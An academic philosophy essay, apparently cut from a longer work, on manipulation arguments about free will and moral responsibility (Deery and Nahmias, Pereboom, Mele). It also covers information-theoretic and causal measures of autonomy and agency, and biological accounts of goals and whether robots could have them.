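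Deery and Nahmias rely on an interventionist theory of causation. An intervention changes one variable from outside while holding others fixed, and one variable causes another if some intervention on the first would change the second. If we intervened so that Ernie decided to return the wallet, he would not keep it, so his decision causes the theft. The same is true of Bernie. But an action can have many causes, and they argue that only one of them is normally its *causal source*, the variable with the strongest invariant relation to the action.

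They give two conditions for one relation to be stronger than another. Tierney and Glick, in *Desperately Seeking Sourcehood*, call them reliability and stability:

- **Reliability:** with the circumstances held fixed, the stronger relation predicts the effect under a wider range of interventions on the cause.
- **Stability:** the stronger relation continues to predict the effect across a wider range of changes in the circumstances.

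De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, illustrate both reliable and stable relations. A world-class darts player's decisions are reliably related to where her darts land, because if she had aimed at another part of the board, she would have hit that part instead. Shooting someone in the heart is more stably related to their death than shooting them in the leg, because medical help would more often save the person shot in the leg.

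| Possible source of the theft | Reliability | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Diana's decision | High: if she had wanted something else, she would have made a different zygote | Very high: she has allowed for anything that might interfere |
| Ernie's decision | High: if he had decided to return the wallet, he would have returned it | Fairly high, but some events would stop him |
| Bernie's decision | The same as Ernie's | The same as Ernie's |
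| An event before Bernie's birth | Low: changing it would not alter his choices in any systematic way | Low: in slightly different circumstances it would not have led to the theft |

Suppose that just after Ernie decides to keep the wallet, his sister texts him that she has landed on Mars. He is so proud that he forgets about the wallet and walks away. Ernie could not have allowed for this message, but Diana would have foreseen it and designed him differently, perhaps as someone who had switched off his phone. Her decision therefore has a more stable relation to the theft than his does, so she is the causal source of the theft. Nothing in Bernie's past has such a stable relation to what he does, so his own decision is the source of his theft. Deery and Nahmias conclude that Bernie can be fully responsible and Ernie cannot.

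This gives compatibilists a principled reason not to look for an action's source in the remote past. If determinism is true, the state of the world in 1900 and the laws of nature entail that Bernie keeps the wallet. But a small change in that state could have prevented him from ever finding it, whereas his decision would have led to the same result in many kinds of weather and with many kinds of wallet.

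### A mafia boss and a pothole

One cause can be more reliably related to an outcome while another is more stably related to it. Tierney and Glick describe a mafia boss who hires an assassin to kill an enemy, which she does by poisoning his dinner on a Thursday. They think her decision is more reliably related to the murder, because she could have chosen many other methods and times, while the boss could decide only whether to hire someone and whom. But the boss's decision is more stably related to it. An assassin acting on a whim might have given up because of a cold or a good film on television, whereas one with a contract would have carried on. If she had failed, the boss could also have hired someone else.

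Neither decision comes out ahead on both conditions. Tierney and Glick consider several ways of resolving the conflict and find a problem with each.

| Proposal | Problem |
|---|---|
| Neither decision is the source | Neither the boss nor the assassin could be responsible |
| A cause is a source if none beats it on reliability, or none on stability | Ernie is a source too, because his decision is as reliable as Diana's |
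| Reliability takes priority | Only the assassin could be responsible, just because she had more options |
| Stability takes priority | Only the boss could be responsible, and a pothole could excuse a careless driver |
| Causes are sources to different degrees | Ernie and Bernie are sources to the same degree |

In the pothole example, a driver crashes both because he is culpably distracted and because there is a hole in the road. The hole might have led to a crash in a wider range of conditions than his distraction would, but it plainly doesn't excuse him.

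The conflict between the boss and the assassin is debatable because, as Tierney and Glick acknowledge, the number of options a person has depends on how finely we describe them. The problem with degrees seems more serious. Ernie's decision has the same relation to his theft as Bernie's decision has to Bernie's theft. The two men differ only because Diana's decision has a stronger relation to Ernie's theft than Ernie's own decision does. So the proposal works only if a stronger cause elsewhere can make someone less responsible. Torek notes in *How Manipulation Arguments Mischaracterize Determinism* that responsibility does not usually work like this. When several people act together towards a goal, each of them can be fully responsible.

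### Manipulation without a manipulator

Pereboom also describes cases in which a machine that came into existence by chance, or a force field, affects Plum's brain just as the neuroscientists did, but without anyone intending it. He thinks Plum is still not responsible. Deery and Nahmias reply that this machine has no strong invariant relation to the killing, because in slightly different conditions it would not have led to a killing, so they are willing to say that Plum can be responsible.

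That answer is hard to accept when the change is drastic. De Marco and Cyr imagine an incompetent neurosurgeon who tries to turn a very kind woman, Nelida, into a killer. Most of his other patients die, but by luck this operation succeeds. Nelida wakes up with new values, thinks them over and decides to kill her neighbour Juan. Because the surgeon was so lucky, his decision has a weaker invariant relation to the killing than Nelida's does, so she can be fully responsible on this account. She could not be if an expert had done exactly the same thing to her brain, and it is hard to believe that her responsibility depends on her surgeon's skill.

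### Could anyone design a person's actions?

Deery and Nahmias later argued in *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails* that nobody in a universe like ours could do what Diana does, even if determinism is true. Suppose you set up 5,000 dominoes so that the last one will switch on a sign 500 seconds after you topple the first. As you topple the first, a flare leaves the sun, and its radiation reaches the earth just in time to disable the switch. You could not have known about the flare when you started, because no information travels faster than light.

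Diana would have the same problem on a larger scale. If aliens thirty light-years away send a greeting as she makes the zygote, it will arrive thirty years later, and Ernie may stay home to watch the news instead of finding the wallet. As in Hoefer's example of the blue star, what someone does can depend on events far out in space, most of which Diana could not yet know about.

We could suppose that Diana is outside the universe and sees all of it. Deery and Nahmias answer that the story would then assume much more than determinism, and so could not show that determinism by itself threatens free will. They are right that a deterministic world need not contain anyone who could plan our lives in advance. But Pereboom uses manipulators mainly to make determinism vivid. He worries that our actions result from causes beyond our control, whether or not anyone could predict them. His Case 1 also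 needs very little prediction, because the neuroscientists press the button just before Plum starts to reason. De Marco and Cyr add that people often influence each other successfully without being able to predict the exact result.

Torek finds a different contrast between Diana and ordinary determinism. The most plausible deterministic laws work in both directions in time, so if Bernie had acted differently, the microscopic state of the world before his birth would have been different too. Diana, by contrast, is outside nature and would have made her plan whatever Ernie did. Torek compares Bernie's past to the distant effects of Alice's leaving for work at eight. If she had left a second later, a different snowflake might have blown off an Antarctic ice shelf two weeks afterwards. She has no control over the snowflakes, but nobody thinks this stops her controlling when she leaves. The comparison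 will appeal to compatibilists who already accept that the past would have been different if we had acted differently. It is unlikely to persuade anyone who accepts the Consequence Argument, because they think the past is fixed and the future is not.

### How people judge manipulated agents

Phillips and Shaw, in *Manipulating morality*, tested whether people blame someone less for an act that another person intended him to commit. Participants read about a government that destroyed farm machinery and food stores, causing a severe shortage. A group of industrial workers then heard on the government news channel that a village had plenty of food, raided it, and killed innocent people. In one version the government had planned the attack without the workers' knowledge, and in the other it had caused the shortage by accident.

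A second study kept the government's plan the same and varied only whether the workers attacked the intended village. The first study had 78 participants and the second had 334. Higher numbers in the table mean more blame.

| Study | Version | Blame for the workers | Blame for the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The government caused the shortage by accident | 5.32 | 5.05 |
| 1 | The government planned the attack | 4.35 | 6.27 |
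| 2 | The workers attacked a different village | 4.27 | 6.01 |
| 2 | The workers attacked the intended village | 3.89 | 6.05 |

The government's intentions reduced blame for the workers by about 0.6 standard deviations in the first study, a medium effect. The match between plan and action reduced it by about 0.2 standard deviations in the second, a small effect. Participants blamed the government equally in both versions of the second study, so they were not just transferring blame from the workers to the government. A further study suggested that participants saw the government as controlling the workers when it had intended the attack.

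Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, ran seven experiments to find out which features of manipulation affect these attributions. In the first, 480 participants each read one version of one of six stories. In one story, a tourist drops a pill from the top of a skyscraper into a businessman's coffee. The drug makes the businessman desperate to kill someone, and he knocks over a table to kill a man called Cedric, as the tourist had planned. In another version, a pigeon drops a nut into the coffee, which splashes the businessman, and he kills Cedric because he would rather kill someone than be scalded.

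People judged manipulated agents less responsible than agents affected by an animal or object. The later experiments added features of manipulation one at a time, such as the manipulator foreseeing or intending the death. Judgements of responsibility fell most when the manipulator bypassed the other person's mind, for example by implanting a desire, rather than only changing his surroundings. Murray and Lombrozo also describe a 2013 study in which Adam Feltz asked people about Pereboom's four cases. Their judgements of free will, responsibility and blame differed significantly from case to case.

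These results count against Pereboom's claim that the differences between his cases don't matter, at least as a description of what people ordinarily think. They give less support to Deery and Nahmias. De Marco and Cyr point out that the drugged businessman's desires changed far more than the splashed one's, so the tourist's intention may not be what separates the two cases. The values of Phillips and Shaw's workers did not change radically, so we can't tell from the studies how people would judge someone like Nelida.

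### Does it matter where someone's values came from?

The results on bypassing bear on an older dispute among compatibilists, which Mele introduces with two killers. Chuck enjoyed torturing animals when he was young, but not wholeheartedly, so he freely set out to get rid of his reservations and succeeded. He now kills a homeless man. Sally was one of the kindest people on earth until psychologists erased her values in her sleep and gave her Chuck's. She wakes with a surprising desire to kill her neighbour George, finds on reflection that it fits her values perfectly, and kills him.

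Frankfurt holds that only a person's present structure matters, not its origin, so he has to say that Sally acts as freely as Chuck. Mele, and Fischer and Ravizza, think history matters too. Chuck helped to shape his own values, whereas the psychologists bypassed Sally's ability to examine hers and decide whether to keep them. Their view also covers Natalie, a kind woman whose values change in the same way because of an electromagnetic storm. She seems no more responsible than Sally, although nobody manipulated her.

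Bypassing someone's judgement does not always excuse them. Mele describes Carl, who has promised himself not to eat snacks but occasionally gives in. If subliminal messages caused some of his urges, all of which are easy enough to resist, his responsibility would hardly change. A historical theory therefore has to specify how much bypassing is enough to excuse someone. Sally's case is clearer because she lost all the values she could have used to resist.

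Ernie, by contrast, had no capacities for Diana to bypass when she made his zygote, and afterwards he developed like anyone else. If responsibility depends on whether someone's capacities were bypassed, he is as responsible as Bernie. According to *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Fischer similarly thinks Plum can be responsible in Case 2, where the neuroscientists only design him, but not in Case 1, where the mechanism that produces his decision is not his own. This view seems better than Deery and Nahmias's proposal, since it treats Sally, Natalie and Nelida alike. But it requires compatibilists to accept that someone can be responsible for an act that a goddess planned before his birth.

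An adult created in an instant is a good test of both sides. McKenna imagines Suzie Instant, a newly created exact psychological duplicate of an ordinary woman, Suzie Normal. Suzie Instant seems to remember a childhood, and she has Suzie Normal's values and ability to respond to reasons. If both women immediately tell the same cruel lie, Frankfurt would hold them equally responsible. But Fischer and Ravizza require an agent to have taken responsibility for the mechanism she acts on, and it is hard to see how Suzie Instant could have done so before her first act.

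The result is less clear if the test is bypassing. Mickelson counts Suzie Instant among the agents who fail Mele's historical condition. But Suzie Instant had no earlier values or capacities, so nobody could have bypassed them. McKenna thinks that agents like her are just as responsible for what they do as ordinary people are, but for fewer things, because an ordinary person like Suzie Normal may also be responsible for some of her character.

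If McKenna is right, responsibility for an action does not require a particular kind of past. Sally may still have an excuse, because the psychologists destroyed values she already had and would have defended. On this view, an outside influence stops a choice from being someone's own when it overrides their ability to judge and revise their values, but not merely because it gave them that ability and their first values. Sceptics will think the example of Suzie Instant better supports their own view. It seems unfair for her to deserve to suffer for acting on a character she received a moment ago, and they will ask why it would be fairer if she had received it gradually over thirty years.

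## Measuring how far an action is caused from within

Deery and Nahmias compare causes by how strongly they are related to an action, but they do not put numbers on that strength. Researchers in neuroscience, machine learning and artificial life (the study of lifelike behaviour in simulated systems) have tried to measure how much of what a system does depends on its own state and how much on its surroundings.

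### One sensor, one memory, one motor

One example is an agent with three parts, each either 0 or 1. A sensor bit S registers something in the surroundings, a hidden bit H serves as memory, and a motor bit M determines whether the agent moves. S and H are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin before anyone looks at it. To find out how much M depends on H given S, we take the uncertainty about M of someone who knows S, and subtract what would remain if they learned H as well:

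I(M; H | S) = U(M | S) − U(M | S, H)

U is uncertainty, usually called entropy, and I is conditional mutual information. Swapping S and H gives how much M depends on the sensor.

| How the motor works | Dependence on memory, given the sensor | Dependence on the sensor, given memory |
|---|---|---|
| M copies S | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| M copies H | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| M is the exclusive-or of S and H | 1 bit | 1 bit |

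The first two results are what we would expect. In the third case, M is 1 if exactly one of S and H is 1, like a hallway light with a switch at each end. For someone who already knows S, learning H removes one full bit of uncertainty about M, and learning S does the same for someone who already knows H. These two figures cannot be shares of a total, because there is only one bit of uncertainty about M to begin with. For someone who does not know S, learning H removes 0 bits, and the same is true of S without H. The movement depends on S and H together, and neither way of counting divides it between inside and outside.

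Now suppose that M copies H, and that H copies what the sensor registered a moment earlier, S₀. H still provides a full bit of information about M to someone who knows only the present sensor reading, but it provides none to someone who also knows S₀, because S₀ already determines both H and M. So the movement seems to come wholly from within if we look back one step, and wholly from outside if we look back two. H is still the proximate cause of the movement, since flipping H just before the agent acted would change M.

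### Autonomy over time

Bertschinger and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy*, proposed a measure of this kind for a system that changes step by step. If the system's state at step n is Xₙ and the state of its environment is Eₙ, its autonomy is

A = I(Xₙ₊₁; Xₙ | Eₙ, Eₙ₋₁, …, Eₙ₋ₖ)

This is how many bits the system's present state adds to a prediction of its next state, for someone who already knows the recent history of the environment. The measure works well if the system has no influence on its environment and the two do not combine as in the exclusive-or. Otherwise it can be misleading. Imagine a device that holds one randomly chosen bit for ever and displays it on a screen. Anyone who can see the screen already knows the bit, so A is 0, even though the device alone determines its next state. For a system that fully controls its environment, Bertschinger and colleagues therefore ignore the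 environment and use

A* = I(Xₙ₊₁; Xₙ)

which is 1 bit for the device. When system and environment influence each other, these formulas cannot show which of them produced a correlation. Researchers who know how the two are connected can use a "causal" version of the measure to find out, but it still cannot divide up joint effects like the exclusive-or. *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent’s Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment* applies A and A* to agents that learn from rewards, and breaks both down into finer components. This kind of analysis can separate out the joint part, but that part still belongs to neither side.

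A depends heavily on how much of the environment's history it includes. If a deterministic system starts in a known state, a complete record of its environment fixes its present state. Learning that state then adds nothing, so A is 0 however complicated the system is inside. Over a complete history, A can be above 0 only if something in the system happens by chance or its starting state is unknown. Strawson's Basic Argument has a similar structure, in that tracing a person's character back far enough leaves nothing that she contributed, except perhaps luck.

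Anil Seth's measure is based on Granger causality, a method from economics for testing whether one series of measurements helps to predict another. Seth (2010), in *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality*, asks whether a variable's own past helps to predict its future. We first predict X from the past of the external variables Z, with an error ε. Then we predict X from its own past as well, with an error ε′. The "G-autonomy" of X is

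G = ln(variance of ε / variance of ε′)

If a system's own past does not help predict its future, G is 0. If including that past halves the variance of the prediction error, G is about 0.69. In Seth's simulation of predation, evolution increased G.

*Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* (Barrett, Barnett and Seth, 2010) extended the measure to groups of variables. If X has an exact duplicate, neither copy seems autonomous, because the other predicts it perfectly, but the pair is still autonomous. The paper also discusses an equivalence between Granger causality and information theory for normally distributed variables. By the same reasoning, G for such variables is twice the conditional mutual information between X and its own past, given the past of Z, so Seth's measure is closely related to A.

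Both measures rely on prediction, but something can predict an event without causing it. If two identical rows of dominoes start falling together, each domino predicts the next fall in both rows but causes only the one in its own row. The survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) makes this criticism of Seth's approach and adds that the result depends on the statistical method researchers use to make the predictions.

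### The causes of an evolved agent's movements

Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019), in *When is an action caused from within?*, looked for the causes of individual movements. They used a method that Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues (2017), in *What caused what?*, developed for networks whose workings are completely known. For a motor state y and a possible cause x one step earlier, the causal strength is roughly

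α = min log₂ [ p(x | y) / p_cut(x | y) ]

The numerator is the probability of x given y. The denominator is the same probability after a cut that treats parts of x and y as independent, and the minimum is over all such cuts. The actual cause of y is the x with the highest α.

For the agent whose motor copies its memory, knowing that M = 1 raises the probability that H was 1 from ½ to 1, so α is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. In the exclusive-or case, suppose S was 1 and H was 0, so M is 1. Knowing M does not change each bit's own probability, but it raises the probability of this combination from ¼ to ½. The actual cause is therefore S and H together, again with a strength of 1 bit. These probabilities come from giving equal weight to every state the network could have been in, and do not imply that anything happened by chance.

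Juel and colleagues applied the method to simulated agents called animats. An animat moves left or right along the bottom of a grid while a block drifts down towards it. It has to catch blocks of some sizes and avoid others. Its brain has up to eight nodes, each on or off: two sensors that detect a block directly overhead, two motors, and four hidden nodes that can act as memory. In each of three conditions, the team evolved 50 populations of 100 animats for 30,000 generations. More successful animats were more likely to pass on their genomes, which mutated at random.

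| Condition | Sensors | Block sizes to catch | Block sizes to avoid | Runs reaching 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 1 | 3 | 49 of 50 |
| One sensor | 1 | 1 | 3 | 11 of 50 |
| Hard task | 2 | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 48 of 50 |

Every animat needs some memory to tell which way a block is drifting. Those with one sensor or the hard task need more, because they must combine readings from several steps to identify a block's size.

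In the researchers' worked example, an animat moves right at step 15 because its first motor, M1, is off and its second, M2, is on. The nodes that could have caused this are the sensors S1 and S2 and the hidden nodes A, B, C and D.

| Motor state at step 15 | Actual cause at step 14 | α |
|---|---|---|
| M1 off | S2 on, D on | 1.415 bits |
| M2 on | S2 on, B off, C off | 0.415 bits |
| M1 off and M2 on, as a combination | S2 on, B off, C off | 0.415 bits |

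Nodes that are off can be causes too, as B and C are here. S1 connects to both motors but did not contribute to this movement. When the animat moved right again at step 32, S1 was among the causes, so the same action can have different causes on different occasions.

To measure how much of an action came from within, Juel and colleagues divided each α equally among the nodes in the cause. Half of the 1.415 bits goes to the hidden node D, and two thirds of each 0.415 bits goes to B and C. Hidden nodes therefore account for about 1.26 of the 2.25 bits, or 56%. Dividing α equally is a convention, and the researchers acknowledge that the parts of a joint cause are not actual causes by themselves. In the exclusive-or case, equal division would assign half the movement to the sensor and half to memory, though nothing in the calculation of α supports that split.

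They also traced the causes of the causes, stopping after 15 steps or when only sensors were left. The next table compares the two harder conditions with the baseline. For the one-sensor condition, it includes only the 11 successful runs.

| Measure | One sensor | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct causes** | | |
| Strength from hidden nodes | Higher | Lower |
| Hidden nodes' share of the strength | Higher | Similar |
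| Number of nodes in the causes | Lower | Higher |
| **Traced-back chains** | | |
| Strength from hidden nodes | Higher | Higher |
| Strength from sensors | Higher | Higher |
| Hidden nodes' share of the strength | Higher | Not higher |
| Duration of the chain | Longer | Longer |

Animats with one sensor seem to make up for the missing one by relying on memory. Those with the hard task have to distinguish more kinds of block using the same few movements, so their actions depend on more nodes at once, including sensors. The causal chains show that causes persisted inside these animats for longer than in the baseline condition, although the direct causes alone might suggest that the hard task made the animats less dependent on their inner states.

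These animats are deterministic, since the state of the nodes at one step fixes what the hidden nodes and motors do at the next. The method still traces more than half of the movement at step 15 to the animat's own memory, so actions can have inner causes of varying strength without indeterminism. Incompatibilists can accept this, because their objection is that evolution and earlier sensor readings put the memory in that state.

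Juel and colleagues count every sensor reading as an outside cause. This is a limitation because what is above an animat depends partly on where it has moved, so some causes that enter through the sensors began with the animat's own earlier actions.

The method also requires complete knowledge of the agent's wiring. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that observing behaviour cannot replace this knowledge, because very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. In *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, Albantakis (2021) compared many candidate measures of autonomy on agents that had evolved different brains for the same navigation task. This comparison helps to separate measures that reflect what an agent does from those that reflect how it is built, but researchers disagree about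 whether autonomy should depend on how an agent is built.

### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

A system's actions can be caused from within without the system having a goal. A clock's mechanism moves its hands, but the clock is not trying to tell the time. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose a test for whether a system is pursuing a goal. Roughly, agents are systems that would change how they act if their actions affected the world differently.

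In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square otherwise. The floor is icy, so a quarter of the time the mouse slides the opposite way. If it heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it heads left, 0.30. Now suppose the cheese is moved so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse can discover this over many trials. If the mouse starts heading left, it was going right *because* that led to cheese. A rock that happens to block a pipe fails the test, because the rock would not change if the pipe were wider.

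The test resembles Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that an agent's deliberation respond to reasons, but it is much easier to pass because the mouse does not have to understand moral reasons or see itself as open to blame.

Kenton and colleagues apply the test to a thermostat whose heater has been altered to cool the room. The thermostat still switches the heater on when the room is cold, so it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat *together with the process that created it* does count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues draw the same conclusion about software trained by rewards. The training process is an agent, but the finished program generally is not if it can no longer learn.

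Juel's animats would probably fail for the same reason. If someone swapped an animat's left and right motors, its fixed wiring would usually keep sending the old signals, although evolution would have produced different wiring if the motors had always been that way round. So a large share of the causes of an animat's movements can lie within it, even though the evolution that shaped those movements for catching blocks took place outside it.

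*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticises the test for giving a yes-or-no answer to what seems to be a matter of degree, and for assuming we already know which variables represent what an agent wants. It also points out that the answer can depend on how we draw the causal diagram. The test finds an agent if we draw the mouse's decision rule and the position of the cheese as separate variables, but not if we leave them out, although the two diagrams describe essentially the same situation. The paper instead measures how well we can predict a system's behaviour by supposing it pursues a certain goal.

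### Must a cause exist for itself?

Tononi and Albantakis, two of the researchers behind the animat study, defend a much stronger claim in *Only what exists can cause* (2022). With their colleagues, they argue that a person's conscious decisions truly cause her actions and that her neurons do not. They rely on integrated information theory, which starts from experience rather than the brain. According to the theory, every experience exists for the subject who has it, is specific and unified, and has definite borders and a structure. A physical basis for experience must have corresponding features, which the theory defines in terms of causes and effects. Its parts must affect one another and form a whole, so that dividing the system would destroy some of its causal power. The quantity φ measures how much would be lost.

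Many overlapping groups of neurons have some φ. The theory holds that only the group with the most, which Tononi and colleagues call the main complex, exists in its own right. Everything else, including rocks, bodies and the individual neurons in the complex, exists only from the point of view of a conscious observer. Since only what exists in its own right can cause anything, they conclude that the person causes the action, not the neurons. They share Kim's premise that one cause excludes the other, but reach the opposite conclusion from his worry that neurons leave the mind nothing to do.

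They require a free agent to be conscious of alternatives, weigh reasons, decide, and control the action. The alternatives only have to exist in her mind, not as different futures open to her brain. They therefore think she could be free even if a computer could predict her choice from her neurons a few seconds beforehand. If her reasons cause her decision, it should be predictable. But they also think that if determinism were true, nothing could ever have gone differently, and they rely on indeterminism to keep the distant future open. It is not obvious why predictability over decades should matter to responsibility if predictability over seconds does not.

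Tononi and colleagues apply the theory to a computer of 117 logic gates that exactly reproduces the behaviour of a system of four. The small system forms a single entity, but the computer as a whole has a φ of zero, so in their view it does not exist for itself and cannot cause anything. The same would apply to a present-day computer simulating a human brain, and presumably to one running Juel's animats, no matter how much of each movement the causal analysis traces to hidden nodes.

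Yurchenko (2024) objects in *Integrated Information Theory 4.0 is both Weakly Panpsychist and Strongly Dualist* that this account of free will is dualist and resembles the folk-psychological one. Tononi and colleagues deny that their view leaves room for dualism because, they argue, experience does not exist *in addition to* the neurons. A more basic objection is that high integration does not show that the parts are unreal. A reductionist can agree that dividing the main complex would destroy some of its causal power, and explain the loss by how the neurons affect one another. Illusionists such as Frankish would also reject the theory's starting point, because they do not think introspection reveals the nature of experience beyond doubt.

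Another difficulty is the rule that only the group with the most φ exists. Suppose a person's main complex became part of a larger network with a higher φ. She would no longer exist as a separate entity and would cause nothing, even if her neurons kept firing just as before. Whether she causes her actions would then depend partly on what surrounds her, which is odd for a theory of intrinsic existence.

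Tononi and colleagues suggest comparing four ways a person's hand might move: a reflex, magnetic stimulation of the motor cortex, an urge like those Libet studied, and a considered choice between charities. They predict that the causes of the last two will begin in the main complex, and that the considered choice will have stronger causes than the urge. Such results would support their account of where voluntary actions start, but a neuroscientist who thinks the main complex is simply a group of neurons could expect the same results, so they would not show that neurons cause nothing.

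### Where to draw the boundary and how far back to look

All these measures need a boundary between the system and its surroundings. Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that there are usually several reasonable ways to draw one. They mention Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings depending on what the person is doing with it. They conclude that whether a system is the source of its actions, or an agent at all, depends on what they consider arbitrary choices. Kenton and colleagues also acknowledge that their test depends on which variables are chosen.

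Some researchers hope to calculate where a system's boundary lies. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, suggest adding variables to a system for as long as this improves predictions of its future. They prove that a larger system never scores lower on A or A*, so by these measures Ted and his fridge together are at least as autonomous as Ted. The boundary therefore belongs where further additions stop helping, and in practice someone must decide how much improvement is enough. *How causal analysis can reveal autonomy in models of biological systems* (2017) instead looks for groups of parts that are more integrated than the alternatives around them, and finds such borders in a model of the cell cycle.

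These proposals disagree about what counts as inside the system. Juel and colleagues put the boundary at the sensors. Tononi and colleagues put it within the brain, so if someone who has decided not to drink gives in to an overwhelming urge, they count the urge as an outside influence. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) groups the body with the environment and puts the boundary between this physical level and a higher level of description. A craving might be an internal cause on the first proposal and an external one on the second, and we could not choose between them by measuring the brain further. Some boundaries are still better than others for a given question. For example, to decide whether to blame Ted or the person who drugged him, we need a boundary that separates the two.

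The measures also don't settle how far back to trace an action. Juel and colleagues stopped at 15 steps so that they could compare different moments, and they note that philosophers still disagree about whether the causes of an event's causes are always causes of the event. In a standard counterexample, a falling boulder makes a hiker duck, and ducking saves her life, but it seems wrong to say that the boulder caused her to survive. So even if events in 1900 are among the causes of Ted's character, and his character causes him to get up, it does not automatically follow that those events cause him to get up. But this doesn't answer the Consequence Argument, which relies on what the past and the laws *entail*, because entailment does carry over from one step to the next.

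### Is a large inner share enough?

Even with an agreed boundary and time limit, a large inner share would not be enough to make an action someone's own. The device that holds the same bit forever gets the highest A* score possible for a one-bit system, but nobody would call what it does choosing. Frankfurt's unwilling addict takes the drug because of a craving inside him that he wishes he did not have. After the psychologists replace Sally's values with Chuck's, her decision to kill could come from within her as fully as his comes from within him. If it matters how she got her values, a measure taken at the time of the killing would not detect the difference.

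A small inner share is not always a defect either. When a child runs into the road and a driver brakes, what she sees explains most of what she does. Braking is still her own action, and she would have less control over the car if her braking depended more on her memories and less on the road.

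## How a system could come to have goals of its own

Kenton and colleagues' test can show that a mouse heads right in order to get cheese, but not whether getting cheese is the mouse's own goal or one that a trainer gave it. Some biologists and philosophers think a system has goals of its own if it has to keep itself in existence. Others think its goals are its own because of the selection process that shaped it. Engineers have built machines with a general drive to learn, which leads the machines to particular goals. Some philosophers think a goal becomes fully an agent's own only when the agent has examined and kept it.

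### Keeping oneself going

Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, argue that an artefact gets its purpose from a designer or user, whereas an organism's activity helps maintain the conditions the organism needs to exist. They identify these conditions with the organism's goal. A knife is for cutting, but its being blunt is bad only for the cook. A heart pumps the blood that keeps the heart itself alive. No cause has to act from the future, because what the heart does now affects whether it exists later.

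In the 1970s the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called systems of this kind autopoietic, or self-producing. An autopoietic system continually makes its own components and the boundary between itself and its surroundings. In a bacterium, enzymes help build the membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes close enough together to work. A car factory is not autopoietic, because it makes cars rather than its own parts.

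Ezequiel Di Paolo argued in 2005 that for conditions to be better or worse for a cell, the cell must both produce itself and have what he called adaptivity. This is the capacity to detect that it is moving towards the limits of what it can survive, and to turn back. A cell without it might not respond as its surroundings got worse, and go on producing itself until they killed it. The bacterium *E. coli* seems to have something similar to adaptivity. It swims fairly straight for longer before tumbling into a new direction when the concentration of sugar is rising than when it is falling.

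A candle flame also helps to maintain itself, since it melts and vaporises the wax that it burns. According to *A Tale of Two Principles*, Varela's theory does not clearly distinguish this from the self-production of living things. Alvaro Moreno, Matteo Mossio and Maël Montévil therefore require "closure of constraints", which Montévil and Mossio (2015) define as mutual dependence among the constraints that maintain a system. A constraint affects a process but stays the same during it. An enzyme speeds up a reaction and is unaltered by it. If the reaction produces part of the membrane, the membrane depends on the enzyme. *Scaffolding layered control architectures through constraint closure* explains that a set of constraints is closed when each one depends on another in the set and also helps to produce another. A bacterium's enzymes and membrane fit this description. A candle does not, because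 the flame does not make the wick that shapes it.

The philosopher Thomas Teufel doubts that anything could be the cause of itself in this way. According to Cuciniello (2026), in *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?*, Teufel objects that a whole with different parts is a different whole. On this view, if a cell has replaced some of its molecules since yesterday, one thing has produced another, which is ordinary causation. Defenders of closure can reply that the organisation persists while the molecules change. That seems enough, because they are trying to explain how a cell can have something at stake, not how it could create itself from nothing.

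### Farnsworth's robots and Seth's brains

Farnsworth (2017), in *Can a Robot Have Free Will?*, uses closure to argue that present-day robots lack free will. On this account, an agent with free will must be a definite self with more than one option, predict what would happen to it under each option, and choose by a goal generated within it. Farnsworth thinks computers could do the predicting and choosing without much difficulty, but that robots fall short because they do not build themselves. People gathered the materials for the Mars rovers, built the rovers and programmed their goals. Farnsworth therefore regards a rover as an extension of its makers, like a very sophisticated hammer, though the rover and its design team together may be closed.

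This is a good reason to say that a rover's goals belong to its makers, but strict closure is a doubtful test. A man with a pacemaker depends on a part that his body did not make and cannot repair, yet his goals are still his own. Surprisingly, a colony of robots that mined its own materials and built and repaired its own members might count as closed, and Farnsworth leaves open the possibility of synthetic agents with free will.

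Anil Seth, whose measure of autonomy appeared earlier, argues in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026) that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. His 2025 article, *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, gives the biological argument in detail. The same program can run on different hardware, but what brain cells do is hard to separate from what they are, because every neuron is also keeping itself alive. Some neurons may fire partly to prevent damaging chemicals from building up. Seth also thinks that brains evolved to make predictions largely to regulate the body, and that emotions feel good or bad because they are involved in this regulation. Simulating these processes need not reproduce them, just as simulating rain on a computer does not make anything wet.

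Seth's argument is about experience, and goals may be different. He accepts that intelligence is broadly a matter of what a system does, so a good enough simulation of intelligence can be the real thing, just as a computer really does play a version of chess. If having a goal is like playing chess, a machine could have one without being alive. But if having a goal of one's own requires that success or failure *feel* like something, and Seth is right about consciousness, no present computer has one. Noema's *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious* contrasts Seth's view of life with that of Blaise Agüera y Arcas and James Manyika, who argue in an essay that life is "inherently computational".

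### Stamps and hunger strikes

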